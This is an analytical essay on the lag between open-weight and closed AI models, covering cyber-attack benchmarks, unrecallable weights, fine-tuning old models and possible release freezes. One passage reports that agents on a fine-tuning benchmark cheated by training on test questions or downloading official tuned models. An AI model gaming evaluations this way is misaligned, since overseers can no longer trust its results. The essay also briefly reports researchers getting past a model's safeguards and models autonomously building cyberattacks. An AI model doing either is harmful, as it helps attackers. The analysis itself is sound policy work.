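K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. An attacker who can keep trying may care more about K3's one success than about the average. Neither figure is much of a guide to attacks on a well-defended company, since the simulated network has no defenders and no penalty for triggering alarms. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a similar pattern, in which K3 was much better than GLM-5.2 at long attacks but had no confirmed solutions on the hardest set.

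The institutes' joint evaluation gave no lag in months. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told Froman (2026), in *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, that it put K3 about six months behind in cyber, which is his own plausible reading of the results.

By October, the best open-weight model for cyber was GLM-5.3. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, compared it with closed models using a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only cyber skills. In *The Epoch Brief*, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report that GLM-5.3 scored 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and two models from April, GPT-5.5 (162) and Claude Mythos Preview (165). The best closed models had reached 171. Mantell and Stewart warn that some of the scores come from only a few tests.

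This result is consistent with AISI's study and is not evidence that the cyber lag has grown since then. AISI measured the lag at release, while Epoch measured the current lag in mid-October, about seven weeks after Z.ai published GLM-5.3's weights in late August. The model was therefore about five months behind at release, in the middle of AISI's range.

Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, also tested GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) concluded that the model could build complete cyberattacks without human help, an ability Anthropic had first announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. Having this ability doesn't make GLM-5.3 equal to Mythos Preview, which still scored five points higher on Epoch's cyber index.

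### The frontier that nobody outside can see

All these lags start from the day a closed developer released or announced a model, but Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores privately before then. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI took 218 days to release GPT-4 after it finished training, so the lag for any open-weight model that matched GPT-4 is about seven months longer if measured from the end of training.

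The lag behind Claude Mythos Preview can be measured from several dates. scaling01 reports that Anthropic's staff had access to the model from 24 February 2026. Anthropic gave it to selected security teams on 7 April, and released Claude Fable 5, a model of about the same general ability, to all customers on 9 June. Amazon's Ergo reached Fable 5's level on 1 December.

| Starting point | Date in 2026 | Ergo's lag at release |
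|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 available to all customers | 9 June | 175 days |
| Mythos Preview available to selected partners | 7 April | 238 days |
| Mythos Preview available to Anthropic's staff | 24 February | 280 days |

The longer figures are right only if Mythos Preview was at least as good as Fable 5 and the staff had the same version in February that the partners received in April. scaling01 isn't sure the versions were the same. Even the longest figure may be too short, since the model existed in some form before the staff could use it. Nobody outside the companies can make this calculation for the models they are holding back now.

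Open-weight developers have unreleased models too. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Moonshot sold access to K3.1 Pro for almost two weeks before publishing the weights. These delays are short, but they mean the lag between laboratories differs from the lag between the models their customers can buy access to and the models anyone can download.

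A delay in releasing a closed model shortens the measured lag. Suppose a closed developer finishes a model on 1 January, and an open-weight developer publishes an equally good one on 1 July. The lag is six months if counted from the day the closed model was finished, but if counted from its release, it is shorter by however long the developer waited to release it.

| Closed model's release | Measured lag on 1 July | Lag behind the internal frontier |
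|---|---|---|
| 1 March | 4 months | 6 months |
| 1 June | 1 month | 6 months |
| After 1 July | None | 6 months |

The open-weight model is the same in every row. If the closed model is still unreleased on 1 July, the open-weight model even appears to lead.

Anthropic announced in November 2026 that it was delaying the release of new frontier models. The delay does not change K3.1 Pro's lag, because the closed model it matched, Fable 5.1, is already on sale. But the capability gap stops growing unless another closed company releases a better model. The measured lag will shrink only when an open-weight model reaches the level of a model that Anthropic would otherwise have released by then. That may take longer than it seems, because other developers cannot distil a model they have no access to.

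scaling01 argued in July that such delays explained most of Kimi K3's apparent success. In that view, Anthropic and OpenAI had probably already trained Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 but were holding them back because of legal uncertainty. Fable 5.1 did come out on 1 September, less than seven weeks after Moonshot announced K3, though the date on which Anthropic finished training it remains unknown.

Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays are nothing new. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February, which puts Fable 5's release 114 days later, about half of GPT-4's 218-day delay. If those two cases are typical, delays have become shorter, and open-weight models have gained more on the internal frontier than on the public one. But two models, one with an assumed date, are weak evidence, and neither provides information about delays in late 2026.

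### Which lag to use

The public frontier is the right one for commercial competition, because customers can't buy an unreleased model. They need to know the current lag, preferably on private tests that resemble their own work. Price also matters. A full run of AISI's network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, but a customer could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. For some jobs the lag hardly matters. For example, a programmer who checks every line may be satisfied with a model as good as the best closed ones from a year ago.

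Cyber defenders need to know how long they have between when a closed model first gains a dangerous ability and when anyone can download a model that has it. They should use cyber tests and count from the closed model's first limited release, not from general sale. They also need a forecast of when open models will catch up, whereas most published lags measure how far behind open models are now. In July, scaling01 estimated that Kimi K3 was about five months behind, but that Chinese models would need about eleven months from April to match Mythos Preview. The eleven-month estimate was too long for general ability, as K3.1 Pro had passed Fable 5 on the Progress Index by 4 November, seven months after Mythos Preview's launch. On Epoch's cyber index, however, no open-weight model had matched Mythos Preview by late October.

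Military advantage depends on the best models each government can use, released or not. For the United States and China, the relevant comparison is therefore between their internal frontiers, which public benchmarks can't measure. McGuire's estimate that China is six to eight months behind covers only the models that outsiders have tested. The number of chips also matters, because a country with more can run more copies of an equally good model. If a country has no leading laboratory and can't rely on an ally's closed models, the best it can use is the best open-weight model it has downloaded. Its lag is the gap between that model and the internal frontier of the country it faces.

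## Why released weights cannot be recalled, and how their value changes with age

If a country relies on a downloaded model, its copy will run as before even if the developer deletes the original files, rewrites the licence or goes bankrupt. But closed models keep improving, so the country can fall behind even though its copy works as well as it did when downloaded.

### How copies spread

Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July 2026 as 96 files on Hugging Face, according to Notebookcheck. Everyone who downloaded them has an exact copy and can pass on identical copies. People often copy open-weight models to other websites, called mirrors, or share them by torrent. In a torrent, people who have a file send pieces of it directly to those who want it, and a short code calculated from each piece lets recipients check that nobody has altered it. Closing a website does not stop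 a torrent, because the files are on the computers of everyone taking part.

Altered copies appear quickly too. According to Faizee's *Kimi K3 GGUF*, the software company Unsloth published compressed versions of K3 on 29 July, two days after the release. Compression rounds the weights so that each takes up fewer bits, which makes the model smaller and usually slightly worse. NVIDIA published another version in its own number format. A search for exact copies of Moonshot's files would miss all of these.

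Fine-tuned versions are even harder to trace. Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* points out that companies routinely fine-tune, compress or distil Chinese models and add their own data, until it is hard to say where the foreign model ends and the domestic one begins. For example, the American coding company Cursor launched Composer 2 in March 2026, built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. Moonshot confirmed the connection in response to outside reports (Willison, 2026).

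Özcan and colleagues write that open-weight models come with "no undo button". Nobody has a list of the people who hold copies. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives 2.7 billion downloads of Chinese models and 1.7 billion of American ones on Hugging Face. Automated systems often download the same model repeatedly, so the number of holders is unknown but certainly far smaller. A developer can sue a company that openly breaks the licence, but not people it doesn't know about.

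### Two failed recalls

Meta planned to approve researchers one by one for access to the weights of its first LLaMA model, under a licence that ruled out commercial use. On 3 March 2023, someone posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan, and Meta could not recall them. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reports that Meta did not deny the leak and defended its policy of sharing models with researchers.

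Meta then tried to contain the leak with takedown requests. Hugging Face removed the copies on its site, and its chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users against uploading more. On 20 March Meta asked GitHub, a site where programmers share code, to remove a script that downloaded the weights, and GitHub did so the next day. The torrent continued to circulate despite these removals.

By then other people were already building on the model. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software for running LLaMA on ordinary computers. Most programs for running models at home are now built on llama.cpp, and a new version of it came out in late November 2026. Meta released the next model, Llama 2, openly in July 2023.

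The takedowns may still have had some effect. A company with legal advice was unlikely to build a product on leaked weights that Meta was trying to remove, so the leak was probably more useful to hobbyists than to businesses.

Microsoft acted much faster in April 2024 but also failed to recall a model. Its researchers published WizardLM 2 and deleted it a few hours later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic output. Several people had already downloaded it and re-uploaded it to GitHub and Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*. Android Authority reported that a link to several mirrors was circulating in the model's own chat group. Two years later, the official *WizardLM* page on Hugging Face still listed no public models.

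### How Anthropic switched off two closed models

Anthropic was able to withdraw two closed models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after releasing them in June 2026. Both use the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to selected partners for defensive security work. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export-control order to block every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from both models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) announced the same day that the company was disabling both models for all customers.

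Anthropic cut off Americans too because it had no reliable way to check each user's nationality in real time. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, 19 days after the order. Mythos 5 came back first for a group of American organisations.

Anthropic also changed the safeguards while the models were off. The government had acted on a report by Amazon researchers who had got Fable 5 to identify software flaws despite its safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and answers, which blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases. Fable 5's customers could not decline the new classifier, which also caused more false alarms during ordinary coding. Moonshot could publish a safer version of Kimi K3, but anyone who preferred the old version could keep using it.

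The withdrawal removed two models, but others still had the ability that had worried the government. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from Moonshot's open-weight family, could identify the same flaws. This is Anthropic's account of a dispute in which it had an interest, but the government did lift the controls.

The day after the order, Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under a permissive licence and promoted it as a model that people in any country could download and run. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) describes the release as a response to the order. Z.ai can't have trained the model overnight, so the order could have influenced only the timing and the advertising. Customers who switched to GLM-5.2 got a weaker model than Fable 5, but no government order could take it away.

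### What a ban could still reach

*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) argues that governments can regulate open-weight models even though released weights cannot be recalled. MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on these models. He wants the government to review them for safety the same way as closed ones and ban those that fail. Critics of such bans reply that weights spread around the world within minutes, so only law-abiding companies would comply.

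MacCarthy answers that most people need help to use a large model. They download it from a site such as Hugging Face or run it on servers rented from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and American law applies to all these companies. A ban, he argues, would drive the model underground, where ordinary businesses would avoid it as they avoid other things sold on the dark web. He notes that governments also ban guns and copyright infringement, although some people break those laws. He sees servers and companies outside American jurisdiction as the real gap, and proposes to close it through cooperation with China.

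This argument concerns how released weights are used. It doesn't change the fact that they cannot be recalled, since other copies remain when a download site removes its own. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, similarly argues that developers lose control of weights once they publish them, but that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints. How much such controls would achieve depends on how easily people could find the files elsewhere and whether they could run the model without a cloud company.

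A removed model is often easy to find elsewhere. In 2025, payment companies pressed Civitai, a site for sharing image models, to ban models designed to imitate real people. Civitai gave its users notice, and they quickly organised a campaign to save the files. More than 5,000 of the models later turned up on Hugging Face, according to 404 Media. But Hugging Face is also a large American company, and a law could have covered both sites, so the case doesn't show that users could defeat a national ban.

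File size has some effect on how easily people can copy released weights. Hyperstack, a cloud company, puts Kimi K3's files at 1,561 gigabytes, which would take about 35 hours to download at 100 megabits per second. A 13.5-gigabyte model would take 18 minutes. Even the larger download is practical for anyone with some notice and a big enough disk, though running the model is much harder.

### How much memory a model needs

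The memory required for a model's weights follows from their number and the number of bits used for each:

memory in gigabytes = weights in billions × bits per weight / 8

At 4 bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion weights take up 1,400 gigabytes (2,800 × 4 / 8), while a 27-billion-weight model takes up 13.5 gigabytes (27 × 4 / 8).

| Model | Weights | At 16 bits | At 8 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
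| Smallest LLaMA (2023) | 6.7 billion | 13.4 GB | 6.7 GB | 3.4 GB |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 27 billion | 54 GB | 27 GB | 13.5 GB |
| Muse Spark Open | 816 billion | 1,632 GB | 816 GB | 408 GB |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 2,800 GB | 1,400 GB |

These are minimum figures. K3's files are about 160 gigabytes larger than the formula gives, partly because its 4-bit format also stores a scaling factor for each small block of weights. Developers also often keep a few sensitive parts of a model at higher precision. A running model needs more memory for the text it is processing.

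Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* page explains that the company trained K3 to work with 4-bit weights, so users lose nothing by running it at that size. Compressing it further risks making it worse, and Unsloth's compressed versions still need hundreds of gigabytes. One NVIDIA H200, a data-centre chip, has 141 gigabytes of memory, so K3's files alone fill more than eleven of them. *Kimi-K3 on 16× H200 141GB* describes running the model on two servers with eight chips each. According to Hyperstack, Moonshot recommends at least 64 chips to serve K3 efficiently.

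A ban on hosting would therefore most affect models as large as K3. Individuals and small companies would be almost completely unable to use them, even if they had downloaded the files. The ban would also affect larger businesses that rent computing power, such as Cursor, which used Kimi K2.5 through the hosting company Fireworks AI for both training and serving. Muse Spark Open would be affected less, because a few expensive desktop computers can hold it. The ban would barely affect Qwen3.8-27B, which Willison (2026) ran on a laptop.

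The ban would also fail to reach some of the users governments worry about most. A company with its own data centre can run K3 offline, where regulators are unlikely to notice. A foreign government can do the same, and Chinese hosting companies could keep selling access. MacCarthy is right that a ban could keep the largest models away from most American users, but without China's agreement it would do little to stop a rival state.

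A release freeze would not impose even these limits, so its effect depends on how useful the old models remain.

### How further training improves old weights

Cursor's Composer models provide the clearest measurements. Cursor built Composer 2 by training Kimi K2.5, a general model, further for programming. Rush's *A technical report on Composer 2* describes two phases. Cursor first continued the original next-token training on data made up largely of code. It then used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted programming tasks in a close imitation of Cursor's own software and the training strengthened whatever had led to good results. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) reports that the resulting model scored at frontier levels on public programming tests.

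Composer 2.5 followed on 18 May 2026, 60 days after Composer 2. Cursor started from the same Kimi K2.5 weights but used 25 times as many artificial training tasks. Digital Applied (2026) reports gains of 11, 6 and 7 percentage points on three programming tests. The table combines those gains with the scores in handyai's *Model Drop*.

| Test | Composer 2 | Composer 2.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | GPT-5.5 |
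|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench v3.1 | about 52% | 63.2% | 64.8% | 59.2% |
| SWE-Bench Multilingual | about 74% | 79.8% | 80.5% | 77.8% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | about 62% | 69.3% | 69.4% | 82.7% |

Composer 2.5 nearly equalled Opus 4.7 on all three tests but was far behind GPT-5.5 on Terminal-Bench. CursorBench is Cursor's own test, so its result deserves less weight. However, *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* reports that the model ranked third on Artificial Analysis' independent index of coding agents, which supports the general picture. Cursor achieved this with weights that were no longer Moonshot's best, since Moonshot had released a newer base, Kimi K2.6, a month earlier.

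Cursor's own training took 85% of the total computing budget for Composer 2.5, according to Build Fast with AI (2026), and all of the evidence for the improvement concerns programming. Cursor offers the model only through its own products, so a hobbyist or university with a copy of Kimi K2.5 gained nothing from Cursor's work except the published description of the method. This would be the normal situation under a strict freeze, where a company could improve its own copy but other people's copies would stay the same.

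Fine-tuning may become much easier for people without Cursor's resources, because AI agents are learning to do it. *PostTrainBench* (2026) gives an agent one H100 chip and ten hours to turn a small base model into a useful assistant by itself. A base model has been trained to predict text but not to follow instructions, so it does badly on most tests. The benchmark covers four base models and scores the results on seven tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and health advice.

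In March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2% on average at tuning base models, compared with 51.1% for the versions tuned by the models' own developers. In Moonshot's tests that summer, Claude Fable 5 reached 41.4% and Kimi K3 36.6% with the same base models. Moonshot used a different chip, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but the chip alone is unlikely to explain an improvement of this size.

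*TrainExplorer* (2026) reports results for one of the four, Qwen3-4B. The base model scored 4.5%, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent raised that to 36.5%, and Alibaba's official version scored 44.8%. The agent thus achieved about 80% of the improvement from Alibaba's own tuning. The agent's version was better than the official one at calling software functions (93.5% against 84%) but much worse at creative writing (14% against 49%).

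These agents are recovering what the original developers had already achieved, so the benchmark is weak evidence of whether agents could push old models towards a newer frontier. Some agents also cheated, for example by training on the test questions or downloading an official tuned version instead of making one. Still, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 34.3% as an agent, about the same as Claude Opus 4.8. So even if a freeze came with a loss of access to closed models, people would have open-weight models that can fine-tune other open-weight models.

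### What tools and extra computation add

The same weights can also do more with better software around them. Moonshot tested K3 with and without tools, such as a program for running Python code, and reports the same comparison for Claude Fable 5. Humanity's Last Exam consists of very difficult academic questions, while CharXiv and ZeroBench test how well a model understands charts and other images.

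| Test | Kimi K3, no tools | Kimi K3, tools | Claude Fable 5, no tools | Claude Fable 5, tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 43.5% | 56.0% | 53.3% | 63.0% |
| CharXiv | 84.8% | 91.3% | 88.9% | 93.5% |
| ZeroBench | 23% | 41% | 23% | 46% |

K3 gained up to 18 points without any change to its weights, but Fable 5 gained almost as much on the first two tests and more on the third. Better tools make an old model more useful without necessarily bringing it closer to the frontier, because owners of newer models can use them too. Switching tools may also make little difference. On DeepSWE, a programming test, K3 scored 67.5% with Moonshot's own coding program and 67.3% with a much simpler one.

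Users can also get more from old weights by spending more computation on each task. K3 has three settings for how long it reasons before answering, and users can run a model several times and keep the best result. In the British and American tests, K3 completed a simulated network attack in one of ten attempts. If its true chance is 10% per attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is 1 − 0.9ⁿ, or 65% for ten attempts and 90% for 22.

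That 10% is very uncertain because it rests on one success. Repetition works only if someone can tell which attempt succeeded, and it can't supply an ability that the model lacks altogether. K3 never took full control of its target in ExploitBench, and nothing in the results suggests that more attempts would have changed that. As chips become cheaper, owners of both old and new models will be able to afford more repetition.

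### How old weights lose value

A model learns about the world from its training data, which ends on a certain date. Llama 4's training data ends in August 2024, so by itself the model has no information about later elections, laws or software. Programmers notice this quickly, because an old model recommends functions that newer versions of a program no longer have.

This problem is fairly easy to fix. Willison (2026) quotes a one-paragraph notice that was enough to correct a gap in Claude's knowledge. It stated that Anthropic had suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June and later restored them, and that these events came after the end of Claude's training data. Nobody can write a notice for everything that has happened since 2024, but a model with a search tool can look up what it needs. K3 scored 91% on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, and Fable 5 scored 88%.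 People who run a model offline, or who lose their internet connection in a war, would have to store up-to-date documents themselves.

Competition from newer models is harder to make up for. How much value an old model loses to it depends on whether its user needs a fixed standard of work or has to keep up with rivals. A hospital that uses K3 to summarise patients' notes will get equally good summaries in 2029, so the model loses very little value for that job. A software company loses more if its rivals use closed models that finish the same work faster or with fewer mistakes.

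### How the lag would grow during a freeze

A simple formula describes the second kind of loss. L0 is the lag in months when the freeze starts, t is the number of months since then, and r is the share of the closed models' progress that people recover by improving old weights. At r = 0 the old models don't improve, and at r = 1 they improve as fast as the closed ones.

After t months the frontier has moved forward by t months, and the best open-weight ability has moved forward by r × t months' worth of the same progress. The lag has therefore grown by the difference:

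lag after t months = L0 + (1 − r) × t

The figures below are an illustration with L0 = 3, close to the lag on 3 December 2026. They are not a forecast.

| Share recovered (r) | First day | After 6 months | After 12 months | After 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 months | 9 months | 15 months | 27 months |
| 0.25 | 3 months | 7.5 months | 12 months | 21 months |
| 0.5 | 3 months | 6 months | 9 months | 15 months |
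| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |

If a freeze had started on 3 December and nobody improved the old weights, the best downloadable model in December 2027 would still be Kimi K3.1 Pro, 15 months after closed models reached its level. If the old weights were improved at r = 0.25, downloadable models would have gained three months of progress by then, matching closed models from around the start of December 2026.

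The freeze would cause only part of that lag, because open-weight models would have trailed without it. If continued releases had kept the lag at three months, the freeze would account for 12 of the 15 months at r = 0 and 9 of the 12 at r = 0.25. In general, the freeze would add (1 − r) × t to the lag, so its effect starts at zero and grows every month.

In practice, a freeze would have no effect until the day someone would have published a better model, and the effect would then grow in jumps. Moonshot published K3 on 27 July and K3.1 Pro about 100 days later, so a freeze that began on 28 July would have made little difference to the general ability of the best open models until November. It would have made a difference to cyber skills within about a month, because Z.ai published GLM-5.3 in late August.

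The result depends heavily on r, and the best available evidence for r is Moonshot's further training of K3 into K3.1 Pro. By Raschka's dates, K3 matched the level closed models had reached in late April, and K3.1 Pro matched the level they had reached by 1 September. Moonshot thus made up about 131 days of frontier progress in about 100 days, which gives a surprisingly high r of about 1.3.

That is one step by K3's own developer, Moonshot, which had the chips, training tasks and staff used to build the model. Moonshot may also have begun the work before it published K3's weights. An r above 1 would mean that old weights eventually overtake the frontier, which is hardly plausible over several years. The easiest improvements would probably come first, and closed developers would meanwhile train new and larger base models. If r started at 1 and fell steadily to zero over a year, the old weights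 would recover six months of progress and end the year nine months behind the frontier.

The value of r would also differ from one developer or user to another. Moonshot could keep improving its models privately under a freeze, so its r might stay high for some time. Cursor's might be high for programming and close to zero for everything else. A hobbyist who depends on other people's fine-tuned versions could still benefit from new ones under a mild freeze. Under a strict freeze, the hobbyist would have only better tools and whatever training they could do at home. Access to closed models would help anyone who had it, because they could distill those models.

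Old open models can still do harm as they fall further behind closed ones. A freeze that began on 1 August 2026 would have kept the weights of GLM-5.3, which can build complete cyberattacks, from the public. Z.ai could still have sold access to the model, but it could also have closed an attacker's account or switched the model off, as Anthropic did in June. If the freeze had begun on 1 September, everyone who had already downloaded the weights could still have used them to build attacks.

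## Forms a release freeze could take, and how close governments have come

The effect of a freeze depends on when it starts and which countries join it. Weights cross borders easily, so developers in any country that keeps publishing them would supply everyone else.

Suppose a freeze had begun on 1 November 2026, three days before Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, and developers it didn't cover had still released the same models. Raschka's dates then give the following lags.

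| Who stops on 1 November | Best open-weight model on 3 December | Current lag |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| The United States alone | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 93 days |
| China alone | Amazon Ergo | 177 days |
| Both | Kimi K3 | Up to 224 days |
| Every capable country | Kimi K3 | Up to 224 days |

Kimi K3 was 95 days behind when its weights came out on 27 July, and another 129 days had passed by 3 December. The lag in the last two rows would be shorter if an existing model such as GLM-5.3 scored above K3.

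By this measure, an American freeze would have made no difference, although users who avoid Chinese models would not have had Ergo. A Chinese freeze would have nearly doubled the lag. The last two rows are the same only because Mistral published its latest weights before 1 November. The rows would differ in a longer freeze, since Mistral could keep releasing models unless France stopped it.

### Full and partial freezes

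A freeze could cover all new weights or only those above a threshold. A full freeze would block both Moonshot's next flagship and a small model that a student trained for a class. A partial freeze would spare most of the models on Hugging Face, but officials would have to decide what the threshold should measure.

China's draft export rules of October 2026 would restrict any model that meets at least one of three criteria: its training took at least 10²⁶ operations, it has at least two trillion weights, or it ranks in the world's top ten on public tests when its developer exports it. This account comes from Token Runner's *Beijing's Turn* (2026), which goes through the Chinese text item by item.

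The three measures can catch different models. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight in use. Kimi K3.1 Pro uses about 104 billion weights at each step, so it would reach 10²⁶ operations after about 160 trillion tokens:

10²⁶ / (6 × 104 billion) ≈ 160 trillion

People's Daily's *国产大模型引领全球开源生态 累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026) reports that a Singaporean model built on Alibaba's Qwen was pre-trained on 36 trillion tokens. Moonshot also used reinforcement learning, which adds operations that the compute estimate leaves out, so K3.1 Pro may be on either side of the compute threshold. Its 2.8 trillion weights put it clearly over the size threshold. Anyone who has the files can check a model's size, but only the developer knows for certain how much computation went into it.

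Size is also the easiest threshold to avoid. A developer could build a model with 1.9 trillion weights, or distil a larger model into one that size, and lose only part of the larger model's ability.

Unlike the other two, a top-ten rule would delay releases, and so set a minimum lag between closed and open models. A model that ranks eighth in March may rank fifteenth by September, when its developer could publish it freely. A fixed compute threshold would cover more and more models as ordinary training runs grew.

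### Bans on foreign weights

A government can also forbid its own companies to import or host weights published in other countries. Unlike a release freeze, such a ban can cover old models as well as new ones, and it leaves the rest of the world free to download both. If the United States had banned Kimi K3 from American servers, a company in Brazil could still have used it.

A country might also keep new weights within its borders. Chinese developers, for example, could share a model with vetted Chinese companies and sell foreigners access only through an API. This would be a freeze for everyone abroad, while Chinese businesses would keep most of the benefits of open weights. It would probably work only if few companies received the weights, since weights shared more widely can leak, as the first LLaMA's did.

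### What American law allows

The US Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations do not cover technology or software that is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. Posting a file on an open website is enough to qualify. A company may therefore need a licence to send unpublished weights to a foreign customer, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

This exclusion is part of a regulation, so the department could narrow it without waiting for Congress. The exclusion already has exceptions for some encryption software and, since 2020, for files that a machine can use to make a gun.

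In January 2025, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, usually called the Diffusion Rule, which was the first American rule to put model weights under export control. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted all published weights. Training Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over a third of the threshold.

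The rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best open-weight one, because the department reasoned that an enemy would not bother to obtain it when a better model was free. Each stronger open release would therefore have exempted more closed models. The department said the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, which left room for a later administration to decide otherwise. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

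A more direct method would be an order like the one in June 2026 that barred foreign nationals from two of Anthropic's closed models. Posting weights on a public website makes them available to foreigners, so a similar order about an unreleased open-weight model would amount to a ban on publishing it. No court has decided whether the government could do this.

A developer who challenged such an order would rely on the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially reluctant to let the government stop a publication in advance. In 1999 and 2000, two federal appeals courts held that encryption source code is speech, although the first court later withdrew its ruling for a rehearing that never took place. In 2001, a third appeals court agreed that code can be speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order was aimed at what the program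 did.

Model weights are further from ordinary speech than source code is, because programmers write and read source code, while weights come out of an automatic process and nobody can read them. A judge might well give weights less protection. The free-speech objection is still serious enough that a government lawyer would prefer a narrow order about one dangerous model to a ban on all new weights.

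### What a war would add

War would make the government's case easier. The Supreme Court wrote in 1931 that nobody would question the government's right to stop a newspaper from printing the sailing dates of troopships. A model that helps an enemy attack power stations arguably belongs in the same category, but that is harder to argue for a model that is merely good at translation and programming.

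Congress could also pass a secrecy law for AI. The obvious precedent is the Atomic Energy Act, which treats information about nuclear weapon design as secret even when a private citizen works it out. In 1979 the government used it to obtain a temporary court order stopping the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case about six months later, after other publications had printed similar material. An American freeze on releasing model weights would have the same weakness if Chinese or French developers released equally good models.

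The government already has a much narrower power under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it withhold a patent and order the inventor to keep the invention secret. These orders normally last a year and can be renewed, and in a war they remain in force until a year after hostilities end. They apply only to inventions in patent applications, so an order could hide a new training method but not the weights of a model whose developer never sought a patent.

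The government could also slow open releases without forbidding them. The Defense Production Act lets the president put defence orders ahead of other customers' orders, which could leave a company without the chips it needs to train its next open model.

Some developers might stop releasing weights without a government order. In 1940, before the United States entered the Second World War, American physicists set up a committee that held back papers on uranium fission, though no law required it. Only a handful of American companies release leading open-weight models today, so a few informal requests might be enough to stop them.

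### Washington after Kimi K3

The American government came closest to acting in the summer of 2026, against Chinese models. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 in July. Michael Kratsios, who heads the White House science office, accused the company of distilling Anthropic's Fable, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the idea of sanctions the same day.

Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* describes four restrictions that officials had considered the year before. Opponents of regulation inside the administration had blocked all four, but by July 2026 some of those opponents had left, and K3 revived the effort. The Decoder's *Silicon Valley's rift over open source pushes back contemplated White House bans* summarises the New York Times' subsequent report of a new round of debate among senior officials.

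| Option | When officials discussed it | What it would have done |
|---|---|---|
| Trade blacklist, such as the Entity List | 2025 and 2026 | Require licences for dealings with listed Chinese developers |
| Security advisory | 2025 | Warn American companies against Chinese models |
| Hosting liability | 2025 | Let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and paid for any breach |
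| Supply-chain rules | 2025 | Restrict Chinese open models under powers over domestic supply chains |
| Sanctions | 2026 | Penalise Chinese developers financially |
| Cloud ban | 2026 | Forbid American cloud companies to do business with Chinese developers |

None of these measures was a release freeze, because American developers could have kept publishing weights, and so could Moonshot for the rest of the world. Their effects would also have differed greatly. One of Axios' sources expected the Entity List to cut off American access to a developer's models, but the list mainly restricts what Americans may supply to a company. The Commerce Department put Z.ai on it in January 2025, and Americans could still download GLM-5.3 in August 2026. A cloud ban or heavy liability for hosts would have mattered more for a model as large as K3.

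An official ban may not be necessary. One person familiar with the discussions told Axios that purchasing rules, threats of blacklisting and public pressure on companies that use Chinese models were having a slower but more lasting effect.

The technology industry split over the proposals. According to the Times, OpenAI and Anthropic pressed for restrictions on their Chinese rivals, while executives at Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Meta feared that the two companies would use the issue to lock in their lead. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, defended open models in his first post on X, on 24 July. An alliance that Nvidia had started for open security tools grew from a few members to more than 230. David Sacks, an outside adviser to the White House, accused the leading closed laboratories of wanting the government to eliminate their open competitors.

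OpenAI told the Times that both open and closed models have a role and that Chinese progress was a reason for a national framework. Anthropic declined to comment. Christopher Padilla, a former Commerce Department official, thought the dispute was mostly about money and market power. He may be right about the companies, but their motives don't settle whether the security concerns were sound.

By August the administration had backed off and was focusing on making American models more competitive. Industry officials expected no tough measures before Xi Jinping's visit in September, so diplomacy probably affected the timing.

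The government's testing framework also did not restrict open models. It lets companies voluntarily submit closed models for review before release. Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* reports that the text rules out reading the framework as a restriction on open models once they are released. This wording shows that the administration did not want the framework to become a licensing system for open weights, though it does not promise that the government will never stop a release. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought officials were more afraid of a few companies with closed models dominating AI than of Chinese competition.

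How to treat Chinese models remained a separate and unsettled question. The framework depends on developers who want good relations with the American government, and every tool in the table was still available.

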